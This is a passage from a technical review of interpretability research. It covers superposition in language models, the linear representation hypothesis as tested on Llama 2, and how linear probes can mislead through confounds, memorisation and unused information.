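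The lower bound shows that choosing better directions can't greatly reduce the number of dimensions needed. With too few dimensions, some probe must respond to at least 2*k* other features by more than ε/*k* each. At least *k* of these responses have the same sign, so an input that activates those *k* features pushes the readout beyond the tolerance.

Garg and colleagues also proved that adding a bias and an activation function such as ReLU to the readout doesn't change how the requirement grows. This is consistent with the toy network needing the ReLU for superposition, because Garg and colleagues ignore errors below ε, while the toy network's loss counts every small false signal in every output. Removing those signals therefore lowers the loss a lot.

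They also point out that reading a feature and writing it may require different directions. A probe has to be nearly perpendicular to the directions in which the layer writes the other features, and those directions may be close together. Two features stored 60 degrees apart in a plane can both be read perfectly, but each feature's probe then points in a different direction from the feature, and adding the probe's direction to the activation vector changes both features.

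The capacity result makes superposition plausible in language models, since a layer could store a very large number of features in a form the next layer can use directly. But it does not show that trained models do this. It also assumes that few features are active at once, and nobody knows how many are active in a typical activation vector.

### Superposition in trained language models

Researchers can't count the features in a language model because they don't have a list of them. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, therefore treated tokens as the features. A language model's final step scores each token as the possible next word by multiplying the activation vector by a matrix with one row per token. Each row is in effect its token's direction. Vocabularies contain more than fifty thousand tokens, while the vectors have at most a few thousand entries.

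They first studied a version of the toy network in which they could control superposition with a training term that either shrinks the feature vectors or pushes them towards length 1. In weak superposition, the network represents only the most frequent features. The loss comes from the features it drops, so how fast the loss falls as dimensions are added depends on how common those features are. In strong superposition, the network represents all features with overlapping directions, and the loss comes mostly from interference. The average squared overlap falls as 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions, so the loss falls at about the same rate unless a few features are much more frequent than the rest.

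They then examined four families of open models: OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with sizes from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Every token had a row of non-zero length, so all tokens were represented. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/d. They also measured the models' prediction loss on four collections of text and fitted the formula

loss = C/d^α + constant

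where the constant depends on the model family and the text. The fitted exponent α was 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models they derived an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. Both are close to the 1 that strong superposition predicts. Token frequencies in the four collections follow a pattern for which weak superposition would make the loss fall much more slowly.

The output layer is almost certainly in superposition, because it gives each token a direction and has many more tokens than dimensions. The overlaps are weaker evidence of what training achieved, since random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/d. The exponent is suggestive, but an earlier theory, which Liu and colleagues mention, also predicts a loss proportional to 1/d, deriving it from the averaging of noise. Larger models also have more layers, which reduce the loss in other ways.

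Tokens are also an especially easy case for superposition because only one token comes next at any point, so the features never occur together. In the middle layers, a model has to represent many concepts at once, and the evidence for superposition there is less direct. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

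### Polysemantic neurons are a different thing

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Superposition is one explanation for such neurons, and the two are easy to confuse. If an MLP layer represents more features linearly than it has neurons, some of its neurons must respond to more than one feature. The reverse does not follow, because a neuron can be polysemantic for other reasons:

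- The features may be perpendicular but at an angle to the neurons, as in the rotated code. This can happen by accident, when random starting weights assign two features to one neuron and training strengthens both.
- The layer may store features nonlinearly. The second entry of the product code is positive for both "loved" and "hates", which have neither sentiment nor tense in common.
- The layer may have memorised items with arbitrary codes, so that each neuron is active for an arbitrary selection of them. There are then no meaningful features to find, unless one counts every item as a feature.
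- The neuron may represent one concept that the person examining it doesn't recognise. Someone who had never heard of entropy might be puzzled by a neuron that responds both to a gas warming up and to two gases mixing.

Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons in the strict sense, since the residual stream has no neurons but can still be in superposition. Where there are neurons, superposition need not affect all of them. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compute the absolute values of 100 features with a hidden layer of 40 neurons. At intermediate levels of sparsity, many neurons each handled a single feature, usually an important one, while others handled several. The experiment also shows that networks can compute with superposed features as well as store them.

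If the features are perpendicular and only rotated relative to the neurons, a rotation can recover all of them and ideas from disentanglement research apply directly, but no rotation is enough when there are more features than dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore defines superposition by the directions of the features, not by the responses of the neurons. Applying this definition to a trained network requires first a hypothesis about how properties of the input relate to the activations, and then an estimate of the directions.

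*Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that methods such as sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so finding them does not prove superposition. The premise that neurons in language models are mostly polysemantic also came under dispute in 2026.

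## Concepts as directions in Llama 2

The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that a language model's concepts have directions, like the features of the toy network. It goes back to word vectors from the early 2010s, in which the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". Such analogies did not always hold. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reports that one set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one. By its count, five papers had used the hypothesis's name by the end of 2022, and 612 had by December 2025.

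In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) worked out what the hypothesis could mean and tested it on the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2.

### Word pairs and separable concepts

At its last layer, a language model has an activation vector *h* for the text so far, called the context vector here. It also has a fixed vector u_y for each word *y* in its vocabulary. The probability that *y* comes next is

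P(y|x) = exp(h·u_y) / Σ exp(h·u_y′)

where *x* is the text so far and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Park and colleagues consider only concepts with two values. They define each concept by counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ only in that concept. The pairs for the concept male→female include "king" and "queen", and "actor" and "actress". The arrow shows which direction counts as positive.

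Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and language are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English→French and English→Russian are not separable because they can't vary independently. Separable concepts can still be correlated, like shape and colour in the earlier example of bananas and strawberries.

### Reading a concept and changing it

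People have used "linear representation" to mean three things: the word pairs for a concept all differ in the same direction, a linear probe can read the concept from the context vector, or adding a fixed vector changes the concept without changing other concepts. Park and colleagues proved how these three meanings are connected.

Dividing the probabilities of "queen" and "king" cancels the sum in the formula, which leaves

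log [P(queen|x) / P(king|x)] = h·(u_queen − u_king)

If every male→female pair differs by a positive multiple of one direction, the log odds for every pair are a positive multiple of the dot product of *h* with that direction, so the direction is also a probe. It has an advantage over a trained probe, which might learn to use gender as a clue to language if the French training texts were mostly about men.

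Steering adds a vector *v* to *h*, which changes the log odds of "queen" over "king" by v·(u_queen − u_king). To change gender without changing language or any other separable concept, *v* must have a positive dot product with the gender direction between words and a dot product of zero with the directions between words for those other concepts. Reading a concept and changing it can therefore require different vectors, as Garg and colleagues noted for features.

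### Two overlapping directions

Consider a model whose context vectors have two dimensions and whose vocabulary is "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". Let *g* be how strongly the context favours a female word and *f* how strongly it favours a French one, with negative values for male and English. Suppose the model stores gender along (1, 0) and language along (0.6, 0.8), which are 53 degrees apart:

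h = g·(1, 0) + f·(0.6, 0.8) = (g + 0.6f, 0.8f)

Reading the language by taking the dot product of *h* with the language direction gives 0.6g + f, which also depends on gender. A context with g = 2 and f = −1 strongly favours a female word and mildly favours an English one, but its dot product is 0.2, which would wrongly be read as favouring French.

The readout (0, 1.25) is perpendicular to the gender direction, so it gives 1.25 × 0.8*f* = *f*. The readout for gender is (1, −0.75), which gives *g*. Steering has to use the original directions, because adding (0.6, 0.8) to *h* raises *f* by 1 and leaves *g* unchanged, whereas adding the readout (0, 1.25) raises *f* by 1.56 and lowers *g* by 0.94.

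The code therefore has subspace disentanglement even though its directions are not perpendicular. The same method works for any number of concepts if no concept's direction is a weighted sum of the others, which requires at least as many dimensions as concepts. A third concept along (0, 1) would put the layer in superposition. The readout for language would have to be perpendicular to both (1, 0) and (0, 1), and only the zero vector is.

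The word vectors in this model are combinations of the two readouts:

| Word | Gender | Language | Word vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | −1 | −1 | (−1, −0.5) |
| queen | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) |
| roi | −1 | +1 | (−1, 2) |
| reine | +1 | +1 | (1, 0.5) |

"Queen" minus "king" and "reine" minus "roi" are both (2, −1.5), which is twice the gender readout.

### Why ordinary angles mean little here

The 53-degree angle can change without affecting the model's predictions. Multiplying every context vector by an invertible matrix *A* and every word vector by the inverse of *A*'s transpose leaves all the products h·u_y the same, and so every prediction. In the example, the matrix with rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) turns *h* into (g, f), and the inverse of its transpose turns the word vector of "queen" from (1, −2) into (1, −1). For the context with g = 2 and f = −1, the score of "queen" is 3 before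 and after the change, but the directions for gender and language become perpendicular.

The training objective depends only on the model's predictions, so it can't favour one of these versions over the other. Other parts of training, such as the starting weights, still might.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, noted that such a change of coordinates preserves the number of dimensions that a set of directions spans and whether one subspace lies inside another, but not lengths, angles or cosines. A steering vector changes by *A*, as context vectors do, while a probe changes by the inverse transpose, so the cosine between them depends on a choice of geometry that most papers leave unstated. Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights, whose angles are real, but argue that anyone drawing a general conclusion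 from those angles must show that they stay the same across training runs.

### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues therefore chose a causal inner product, under which the word directions of any two causally separable concepts are perpendicular, meaning their product is zero. An inner product generalises the dot product to vᵀMw, where *M* is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive squared length. For the ordinary dot product, *M* is the identity matrix. They proved that, if there are enough separable concepts to span the space, multiplying a concept's word direction by the causal inner product's *M* gives its steering vector.

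Finding *M* directly would require the directions of thousands of concepts. Park and colleagues instead assumed that, for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, knowing the value of one concept helps little in predicting the value of a separable one. For example, learning that the word is French hardly helps to guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption determines *M* except for one free number per dimension. They set all of these numbers to 1 for simplicity, so *M* can be estimated as the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors.

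The four-word model satisfies the assumption exactly. The covariance matrix of its word vectors has rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125), and the inverse has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Multiplying the readout (0, 1.25) by this inverse gives (0.6, 0.8), the direction that steers language. The two readouts have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.6 but a causal inner product of 0.

### The experiments

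Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and its vectors have 4,096 entries. Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts: 22 from a standard collection of word analogies, covering grammar and meaning, four pairs of languages, and frequent→infrequent, with pairs such as "bad" and "terrible". Each concept had 4 to 63 word pairs, with 11 for male→female. They could use only words that are single tokens. "Princess", for example, consists of the tokens "prin" and "cess" and has no vector of its own.

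"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested whether the word pairs for a concept share a direction by estimating the direction from all but one of the pairs and measuring how far the remaining pair extended along it. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the pairs were much better aligned than 100,000 random pairs of words. The exception was thing→part, as in "bus" and "seats", which is a doubtful example of a two-valued concept because a bus has many parts.

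Most concepts were close to perpendicular under the estimated causal inner product. Related concepts, such as the ten verb concepts and the four language pairs, had larger inner products with one another. To the researchers' surprise, the ordinary dot product also worked fairly well on Llama 2, although it made frequent→infrequent overlap with many concepts that should be separable from it. On Google's Gemma 2B, the causal inner product captured the relations between concepts, but the ordinary dot product did not.

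This is weaker evidence than it seems. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) argues that the perpendicularity is trivially true in spaces with so many dimensions and appears even where it shouldn't. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The blocks are also partly a product of the method. The differences for "accept"–"accepts" and "accept"–"accepted" are both calculated by subtracting the vector for "accept", so they would have a cosine of 0.5 even if all word vectors were random, perpendicular and of equal length. Shared words could likewise explain why English→French overlaps with French→German but not with German→Spanish.

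The ordinary geometry may also contain useful information. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) compared word vectors with people's ratings of the words and found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7. These correlations fell after the change of coordinates that turns the causal inner product into the ordinary one. Without that change, the cosines between concept directions had a correlation of 0.76 with how closely people's ratings on those concepts were related. People's associations reflect which properties tend to occur together, while causal separability concerns only which combinations are possible, so a geometry built on separability can remove real information about associations.

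In the reading test, the French→Spanish word direction separated 218 French Wikipedia contexts from 214 Spanish ones, while the male→female direction did not predict a context's language. This test did not depend on angles between concepts.

For steering, the researchers wrote 15 contexts, with ChatGPT's help, in which "king" was Llama 2's most likely next word. They then added increasing multiples of the male→female steering vector. The table shows the most likely next token for three of the contexts.

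| Context | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long live the | king | Queen | queen | queen | queen |
| The prince matured and eventually became the | king | king | em | queen | queen |
| In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a | king | king | her | woman | woman |

The token "em" begins words such as "emperor". The male→female vector raised the odds of "queen" over "king" and left the odds of "King" over "king" almost unchanged. The lower→upper vector raised the odds of "King" over "king" and left the odds of "queen" over "king" almost unchanged. The French→Spanish vector changed neither of these odds.

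These results fit the theory, but the test is easy. No layer comes after the edited vector, so the edit adds a fixed amount to each word's score whatever the context, and no later processing can turn a change in gender into a change in something else. Side effects are a bigger problem when researchers edit earlier layers.

The definition by word pairs also excludes many concepts. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness does not correspond to any pair of tokens, and that a single pair can fit several concepts. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), Park and colleagues extended their framework to give a concept without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal", a vector with a definite length. The extended framework represents a set of categories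 as a polytope, a flat-sided shape with a corner for each category. They tested this on Gemma and Llama 3 with over 900 concepts. The criticism by Golechha and colleagues also covers this work.

### What next-word prediction can recover

The experiments do not explain why a model trained only to predict words should store concepts along directions. Part of the answer is that a model's predictions restrict its vectors much more than images restrict representations in the impossibility theorem. Suppose two models have context vectors of the same dimension *d* and make identical predictions. Let h be a context vector and u_y the vector of word *y*. The models agree on the log odds of every pair of words in every context, so h·(u_y − u_y₀) is the same in both for every word *y* and a fixed reference word y₀. If *d* of the differences u_y − u_y₀ are linearly independent in each model, one can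 solve for h, and the context vectors of one model are those of the other multiplied by a fixed matrix.

This property is called linear identifiability. It rules out the curved scrambling that turned lines of constant size into spirals in the image case, because a matrix keeps straight lines straight. If a probe can read a concept in one model, a probe can also read it in the other. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a similar 2024 theorem, under which a linear property holds either in all models that make the same predictions or in none of them.

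The argument so far doesn't show that any concept is linear. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, added a model of how text arises. In their model, hidden concepts with discrete values, which may depend on one another in any way, produce both the context *x* and the next word *y*. The context affects the next word only through the concepts. For any combination *c* of concept values, Bayes' rule then gives

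log p(y|x) = log p(y|c) + log p(c|x) − log p(c|x, y)

One averages this equation over *c*, giving each combination the weight p(c|y), and subtracts the same equation for the reference word y₀. If the language model has learned the true probabilities, the result is

h·(u_y − u_y₀) = Σ_c [p(c|y) − p(c|y₀)] · log p(c|x) + constant − remainder

The constant depends only on the two words, and the remainder contains the terms with log p(c|x, y). With enough independent word differences, one can again solve for *h*. If the remainder is negligible, the model's context vector *h* is a linear function of the concepts' log-probabilities, equal to a fixed matrix *A* times the list of values log p(c|x), plus a constant vector.

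This needs several assumptions:

- The model predicts the next word perfectly.
- The vocabulary contains enough words with independent difference vectors. For Llama 2 this means 4,097 words, which is easy to satisfy.
- The context and the next word together almost determine the concepts.
- The chosen words differ little in the concepts they imply.
- For each context, adding one chosen word rather than another changes the log-probabilities of the concepts only slightly.

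Requiring the words to differ little makes the differences p(c|y) − p(c|y₀) small. This reduces the signal along with the error, because these differences carry the concepts into *h*. The results on directions and probes also assume that the context alone almost determines the concepts, but "Long live the" leaves the monarch's gender open.

Under these assumptions, two contexts that differ only in a two-valued concept have context vectors that differ along that concept's direction, and a suitable probe gives 1 for its own concept's direction and 0 for the others, as the readouts in the four-word model do. To test this prediction, Liu and colleagues computed a direction and trained a classifier for each of the 27 concepts from Park and colleagues. In Llama 2 and Pythia models, the table of products between classifiers and directions was close to the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal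 and zeros elsewhere. However, they trained the classifiers on the same word pairs they had used to compute the directions, and unrelated vectors in so many dimensions often have products near zero.

### From a linear mixture to single concepts

Recovery up to a linear map is still far from one coordinate per concept. The list in the theorem has an entry for every combination of concept values, so twenty two-valued concepts give about a million entries, and each of Llama 2's 4,096 coordinates may mix all of them. A follow-up paper, *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), replaces this list with the log-probabilities of each concept's values, which takes only 40 entries in the same example, but it assumes that the context almost determines all the concepts.

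Separating the mixture remains ill-posed because many different sets of concepts and mixing matrices produce the same vectors. Labelled pairs, like those of Park and colleagues, can solve this one concept at a time. Doing it without labels requires a further assumption, and the 2026 paper assumes that only a few concepts are likely in any context. It applies this assumption to probabilities rather than log-probabilities because a log-probability of zero means that a concept is certain, not absent.

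### Versions of the hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis has at least three versions, and the evidence differs for each.

In one version of the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has a single direction. The 26 aligned concepts in Llama 2 support this version, but each has only two values, which a line is enough to represent. Engels and colleagues found that weekdays are represented in a circle, which is evidence against extending this version to concepts with more values.

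Another version of the hypothesis holds that a network represents a combination of concepts by the sum of their vectors. In Anthropic's 2024 update, Olah argued that most of the results cited for the hypothesis support this version, since reading with a probe and adding a vector both work on features of any dimension. Klindt and colleagues tested addition in an image network with ten examples, including the elephant and the pink ball, and photographs of a dog, a cat and both together. The sum of the two separate vectors matched the vector for the combined image better than a baseline did (p < 0.00001), while adding the pixels showed no such effect (p ≈ 0.88). Other networks provide exceptions. Lee and colleagues cite work on recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time and store a token's position in concentric layers. If distance from the origin encodes position, scaling a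 vector up changes what it means instead of strengthening it.

The strongest version of the linear representation hypothesis holds that all concepts have linear representations. The circles and concentric layers refute it, and Lee and colleagues list further counterexamples, including spirals for numbers in addition problems. They also describe a 2025 study of two language models in which relations that were frequent in the training data, such as country and capital, had a linear form, while rare ones, such as company and chief executive, did not. No counterexample can refute the weaker claim that some concepts are linear, because that claim allows for concepts that aren't.

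Lee and colleagues therefore propose stating the hypothesis for one model, one layer, one concept and one set of texts. The concept is linear in that setting if a weighted sum of the activations, plus a constant, predicts it with an average error below a tolerance fixed in advance. Specifying the layer also reveals a gap in the theory, because the proofs by Park and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues apply only to the last layer, while experiments mostly find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers and many of the nonlinear ones in the last. Lee and colleagues consider the reason for this mismatch an open problem.

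## Reading concepts with linear probes

A linear probe carries out the test of linearity that Lee and colleagues propose. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced probes in 2016. A successful probe shows that a concept is linearly readable, which is weaker than disentanglement. The concept may not have its own subspace, the probe may also respond to other things, and the model may never use the information.

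### How to train and test a probe

To find out whether a layer represents the tense of a sentence, a researcher first labels a set of sentences as past or present and sets some of them aside for testing. The model then processes each sentence with its weights fixed, and the researcher records the activation vector *a* at the chosen layer. The probe estimates

P(past) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·a + b)))

and training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until the correct labels of the training sentences are as probable as possible. This procedure is called logistic regression. Researchers often add a penalty on large weights, known as regularisation. Finally, they test the probe on the sentences they set aside.

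Accuracy is a poor measure for rare concepts. If 1% of tokens are French, a probe that always answers "not French" is 99% accurate. The F1 score avoids this by combining precision (the fraction of flagged tokens that are French) with recall (the fraction of French tokens the probe flags). AUROC, another common measure, is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher readout than a random negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

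### Probes that may use only *k* neurons

An ordinary probe gives a weight to every neuron in a layer, so it doesn't show which neurons represent a concept. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) therefore trained *k*-sparse probes, which use at most *k* neurons, and lowered *k* from 256 to 1.

In the aligned code for sentiment and tense, a probe with k = 1 classifies the sentiment of all four sentences correctly. In the rotated code, the best single coordinate gets three right, and a probe needs both coordinates to get all four. A concept is spread out if a probe needs several neurons to predict it, and may have a dedicated neuron if one neuron predicts it well.

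A layer with thousands of neurons has too many subsets to test each one. For small *k*, Gurnee and colleagues used an algorithm that provably finds the best subset. For larger *k*, they trained a probe on many neurons, kept the ones with the largest weights, retrained, and repeated.

"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" (Gurnee et al., 2023) probed the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models, an open family from the research group EleutherAI, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The probes covered more than 100 concepts in ten groups, including parts of speech, programming languages and the occupations of famous people. The largest of these models was less than a tenth the size of the leading models in 2023.

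### Compound words in early layers

The phrase "social security" is two tokens, and its meaning is hard to guess from either. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to distinguish 21 such compounds from pairs that shared only one of the two words. Many single neurons made this distinction almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

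Combining neurons solved the problem. Three neurons in one layer all responded to "social security". Each also responded to many other phrases, but hardly any other phrase activated all three strongly, so the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination in the data. Compounds suit this scheme because only one can end at each token, so they are never active together. Superposition did the least damage in the toy network under the same condition.

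The weights were a second piece of evidence. Neurons in roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers combined large input weights with large negative biases much more than neurons in later layers did. The toy network with the pentagon used the same combination to suppress false signals.

The researchers considered this the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model. The probe results alone would not justify that conclusion, because a concept can need several neurons for other reasons:

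- The layer may simply store its concepts at an angle to the neurons, as the rotated code does. Against this, single neurons predicted the compounds better than random mixtures of neurons did, so the neurons are not arbitrary axes.
- The concept may be a union of narrower ones. An "athlete" probe might combine neurons for different sports, in which case only one of them would be active for each athlete.
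- The concept may be an intersection. A probe for living female soccer players might need three neurons, one each for being alive, being female and playing soccer, even if each of those neurons stood for a single concept.

Gurnee and colleagues could not count the features directly. They inferred that there are more features than neurons from how many names and phrases models can recognise.

### Dedicated neurons in middle layers

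To study properties of a whole passage, such as its language, they averaged each neuron's activations over the passage and probed the averages. They found single neurons, mostly in the middle layers, that seemed to represent French, the programming language Go or patent documents. One neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model responded to the word "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages use it.

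They also checked whether the model used such neurons by setting one to zero. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, zeroing the French neuron raised the prediction loss on French text by 8% on average. In the largest, which has about 524,000, zeroing a single neuron raised it by only 0.2%. The loss on text in other languages barely changed. These results are much stronger evidence that the model uses the neuron than a probe's score is, but they don't prove that the neuron responds to nothing else. The French neuron also responded to French names in English text, and random samples would probably miss a very rare second concept.

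The choice of negative examples can hide a second concept even when a neuron often responds to it. One neuron predicted with an F1 score above 0.95 whether a token belonged to a research paper's title, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest came from section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen negative examples to affect the score.

Larger models represented concepts with fewer neurons on average, but there were exceptions. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a large model may replace one neuron for words in capitals with separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. A probe for capitals would then need more neurons in the larger model, even though each neuron is more specific.

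### A probe that reads the wrong concept

Suppose a researcher trains a sentiment probe on 4,000 reviews of films and hotels, half of them positive and half about films. In 95% of the reviews, the review is either positive and about a film or negative and about a hotel. If positive and film are coded as +1, and negative and hotel as −1, the correlation between sentiment and topic is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The table compares a probe that reads only the topic with one that reads only the sentiment and is right 95% of the time.

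| Reviews | Number | Topic probe right | Sentiment probe right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, film | 1,900 | 1,900 | 1,805 |
| Negative, hotel | 1,900 | 1,900 | 1,805 |
| Positive, hotel | 100 | 0 | 95 |
| Negative, film | 100 | 0 | 95 |
| Total | 4,000 | 3,800 (95%) | 3,800 (95%) |

The two probes have the same accuracy. Testing on held-out reviews doesn't distinguish them, because sentiment and topic agree just as often in those. The difference appears only in the 200 reviews where sentiment and topic disagree, which the topic probe always gets wrong. On a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations of sentiment and topic, the topic probe would fall to 50% and the sentiment probe would stay at 95%.

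Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, turned this test into a "spuriousness score". They divide the probe's accuracy on the minority groups by a clean probe's accuracy on the same groups, and the score is the distance between this ratio and 1. They train the clean probe on examples that all have the same value of the other concept, such as film reviews only. The topic probe would score 1, the worst value here, and a clean sentiment probe would score 0.

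*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) describes such a confound in probes that predicted how well the writer of a text knew a language. The probes' scores fell by 37.9% on collections they had not been trained on, apparently because they had learned to use the language and topic of the texts.

### A disentangled code with a mixed probe

Kumar and colleagues also proved that a probe can mix two concepts even when the representation separates them perfectly and one concept alone would give 100% accuracy. Take a code whose first coordinate is sentiment and whose second is topic, with +1 for films and −1 for hotels, and four training reviews:

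- a mildly positive film review, (0.5, 1)
- a mildly negative hotel review, (−0.5, −1)
- a very positive hotel review, (2, −1)
- a very negative film review, (−2, 1)

The first coordinate alone classifies all four correctly, and the closest reviews are 0.5 from the boundary. The direction (0.8, 0.6) also classifies them all correctly, but with every review at a distance of 1. Logistic regression without a penalty tends towards the widest gap in such cases, so it would converge to the second direction. The resulting probe misclassifies a mildly positive hotel review, (0.5, −1), as negative, because its readout is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The direction of the trained probe therefore does not show that the code has coordinate disentanglement.

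This undermines a method for removing concepts from a network. Null-space projection trains a probe for the unwanted concept, deletes the part of every activation vector that lies along the probe's direction, and repeats until no probe succeeds. Deleting the direction (0.8, 0.6) makes the topic coordinate depend on sentiment, because it becomes 0.64 × topic − 0.48 × sentiment. For a very positive film review, (2, 1), this gives −0.32, so a classifier that previously read the topic correctly would now misclassify it as a hotel review.

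To test this on real networks, Kumar and colleagues started with classifiers that did not use the unwanted concept, so successful removal should have left them unchanged. They used one synthetic task and three real ones. In one of the real tasks, the classifier decided whether two sentences contradict each other, and the unwanted concept was the presence of negation words. They also varied how often the task label and the concept agreed, from 50% to 100%. Accuracy on the synthetic task eventually fell to 50%, the level of guessing, at every rate of agreement. On the contradiction task, it fell to guessing at every rate above 50%.

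Stopping the removal early did not solve the problem. When the classifier's accuracy began to drop on the synthetic task with 80% agreement, changing the unwanted concept in the text changed its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal. A drop in accuracy after removal is therefore poor evidence that the network was using the concept, although a method called amnesic probing relies on this inference.

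### Control tasks

A flexible probe may also learn the task itself instead of revealing what the representation contains. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared a real task with a control task. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech, from 45 possible tags, using representations from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising them word by word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

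| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe but was far better at memorising. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may come from making it easier to identify the word.

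*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks do not resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise the tags. A more important limit for disentanglement is that the sentiment probe that reads topic would pass such a control, because topic really is in the representation.

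A control can instead target a particular confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, leaving position as the only useful clue. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

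*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) makes a similar comparison, but its baseline is a classifier that uses only surface features of the prompt, instead of the usual guessing. Its probes predict which of two conflicting instructions a model will follow. A high score is no surprise, because a model that sometimes follows one and sometimes the other must represent the difference somewhere. The more interesting result is that the best probe on Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 0.97, beat the baseline by 17 points.

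### Information the model doesn't use

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested whether networks represent properties that their task doesn't require. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. They trained a second set on the same number of ordinary pairs. In one comparison, where guessing would give 50% accuracy, a probe recovered tense with 82.8% accuracy from a network in the first set and 82.9% from one in the second.

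Most of this information came from the pre-trained word vectors that the networks started with. When they started with random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above guessing and almost the same for both. Ravichander and colleagues also trained networks to compare the first letters of two strings, and inserted the letter *c* into half of the strings at random. The letter was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less information about it. These probes were small neural networks, but a linear probe's score would not show what information a network uses either.

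In a more recent example, *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B to predict the birth years of 8,000 people from the activation vector at the end of each name. The prompts ended in "was born in 19", so the model's next digit gave the decade. To test a probe, they replaced the component of one person's activation along the probe's direction with a second person's, and checked whether the model's predicted decade changed to the second person's.

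| Direction | Prediction error (standardised years) | Error after the edit (squared decades) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe without regularisation | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Regularised probe | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Direction trained on the edits themselves | 0.69 | 6.4 |

Without any edit the second error is also 13.7, so the direction from the probe that predicted birth years best had no effect on the answer. That probe probably predicted better partly because it fitted noise, since it had 4,096 weights and the researchers measured its error on its own training data. However, the unregularised probe also predicted best in a small transformer, where they could train on every possible input, and its plane was almost perpendicular to the one that affected the output.

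Their explanation follows from the formula for a probe's weight on each principal direction of variation in the activations:

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where λ is the strength of the regularisation and *n* is the number of examples. Suppose one direction has a standard deviation of 5 and a correlation of 0.5 with the target, whose variance is 1. Its weight without regularisation is 2.5/25 = 0.1. A second direction has a standard deviation of 0.01 and no real relation to the target, but in 8,000 examples it will typically have a chance correlation of about 0.011. Its weight is 0.00011/0.0001, or about 1.1, which is eleven times as large. With λ = 10,000, the value that worked best on Llama 2, the first weight barely changes and the second falls to about 0.0001. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing λ by the effect of edits instead of by prediction error.

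### How superposition affects probes

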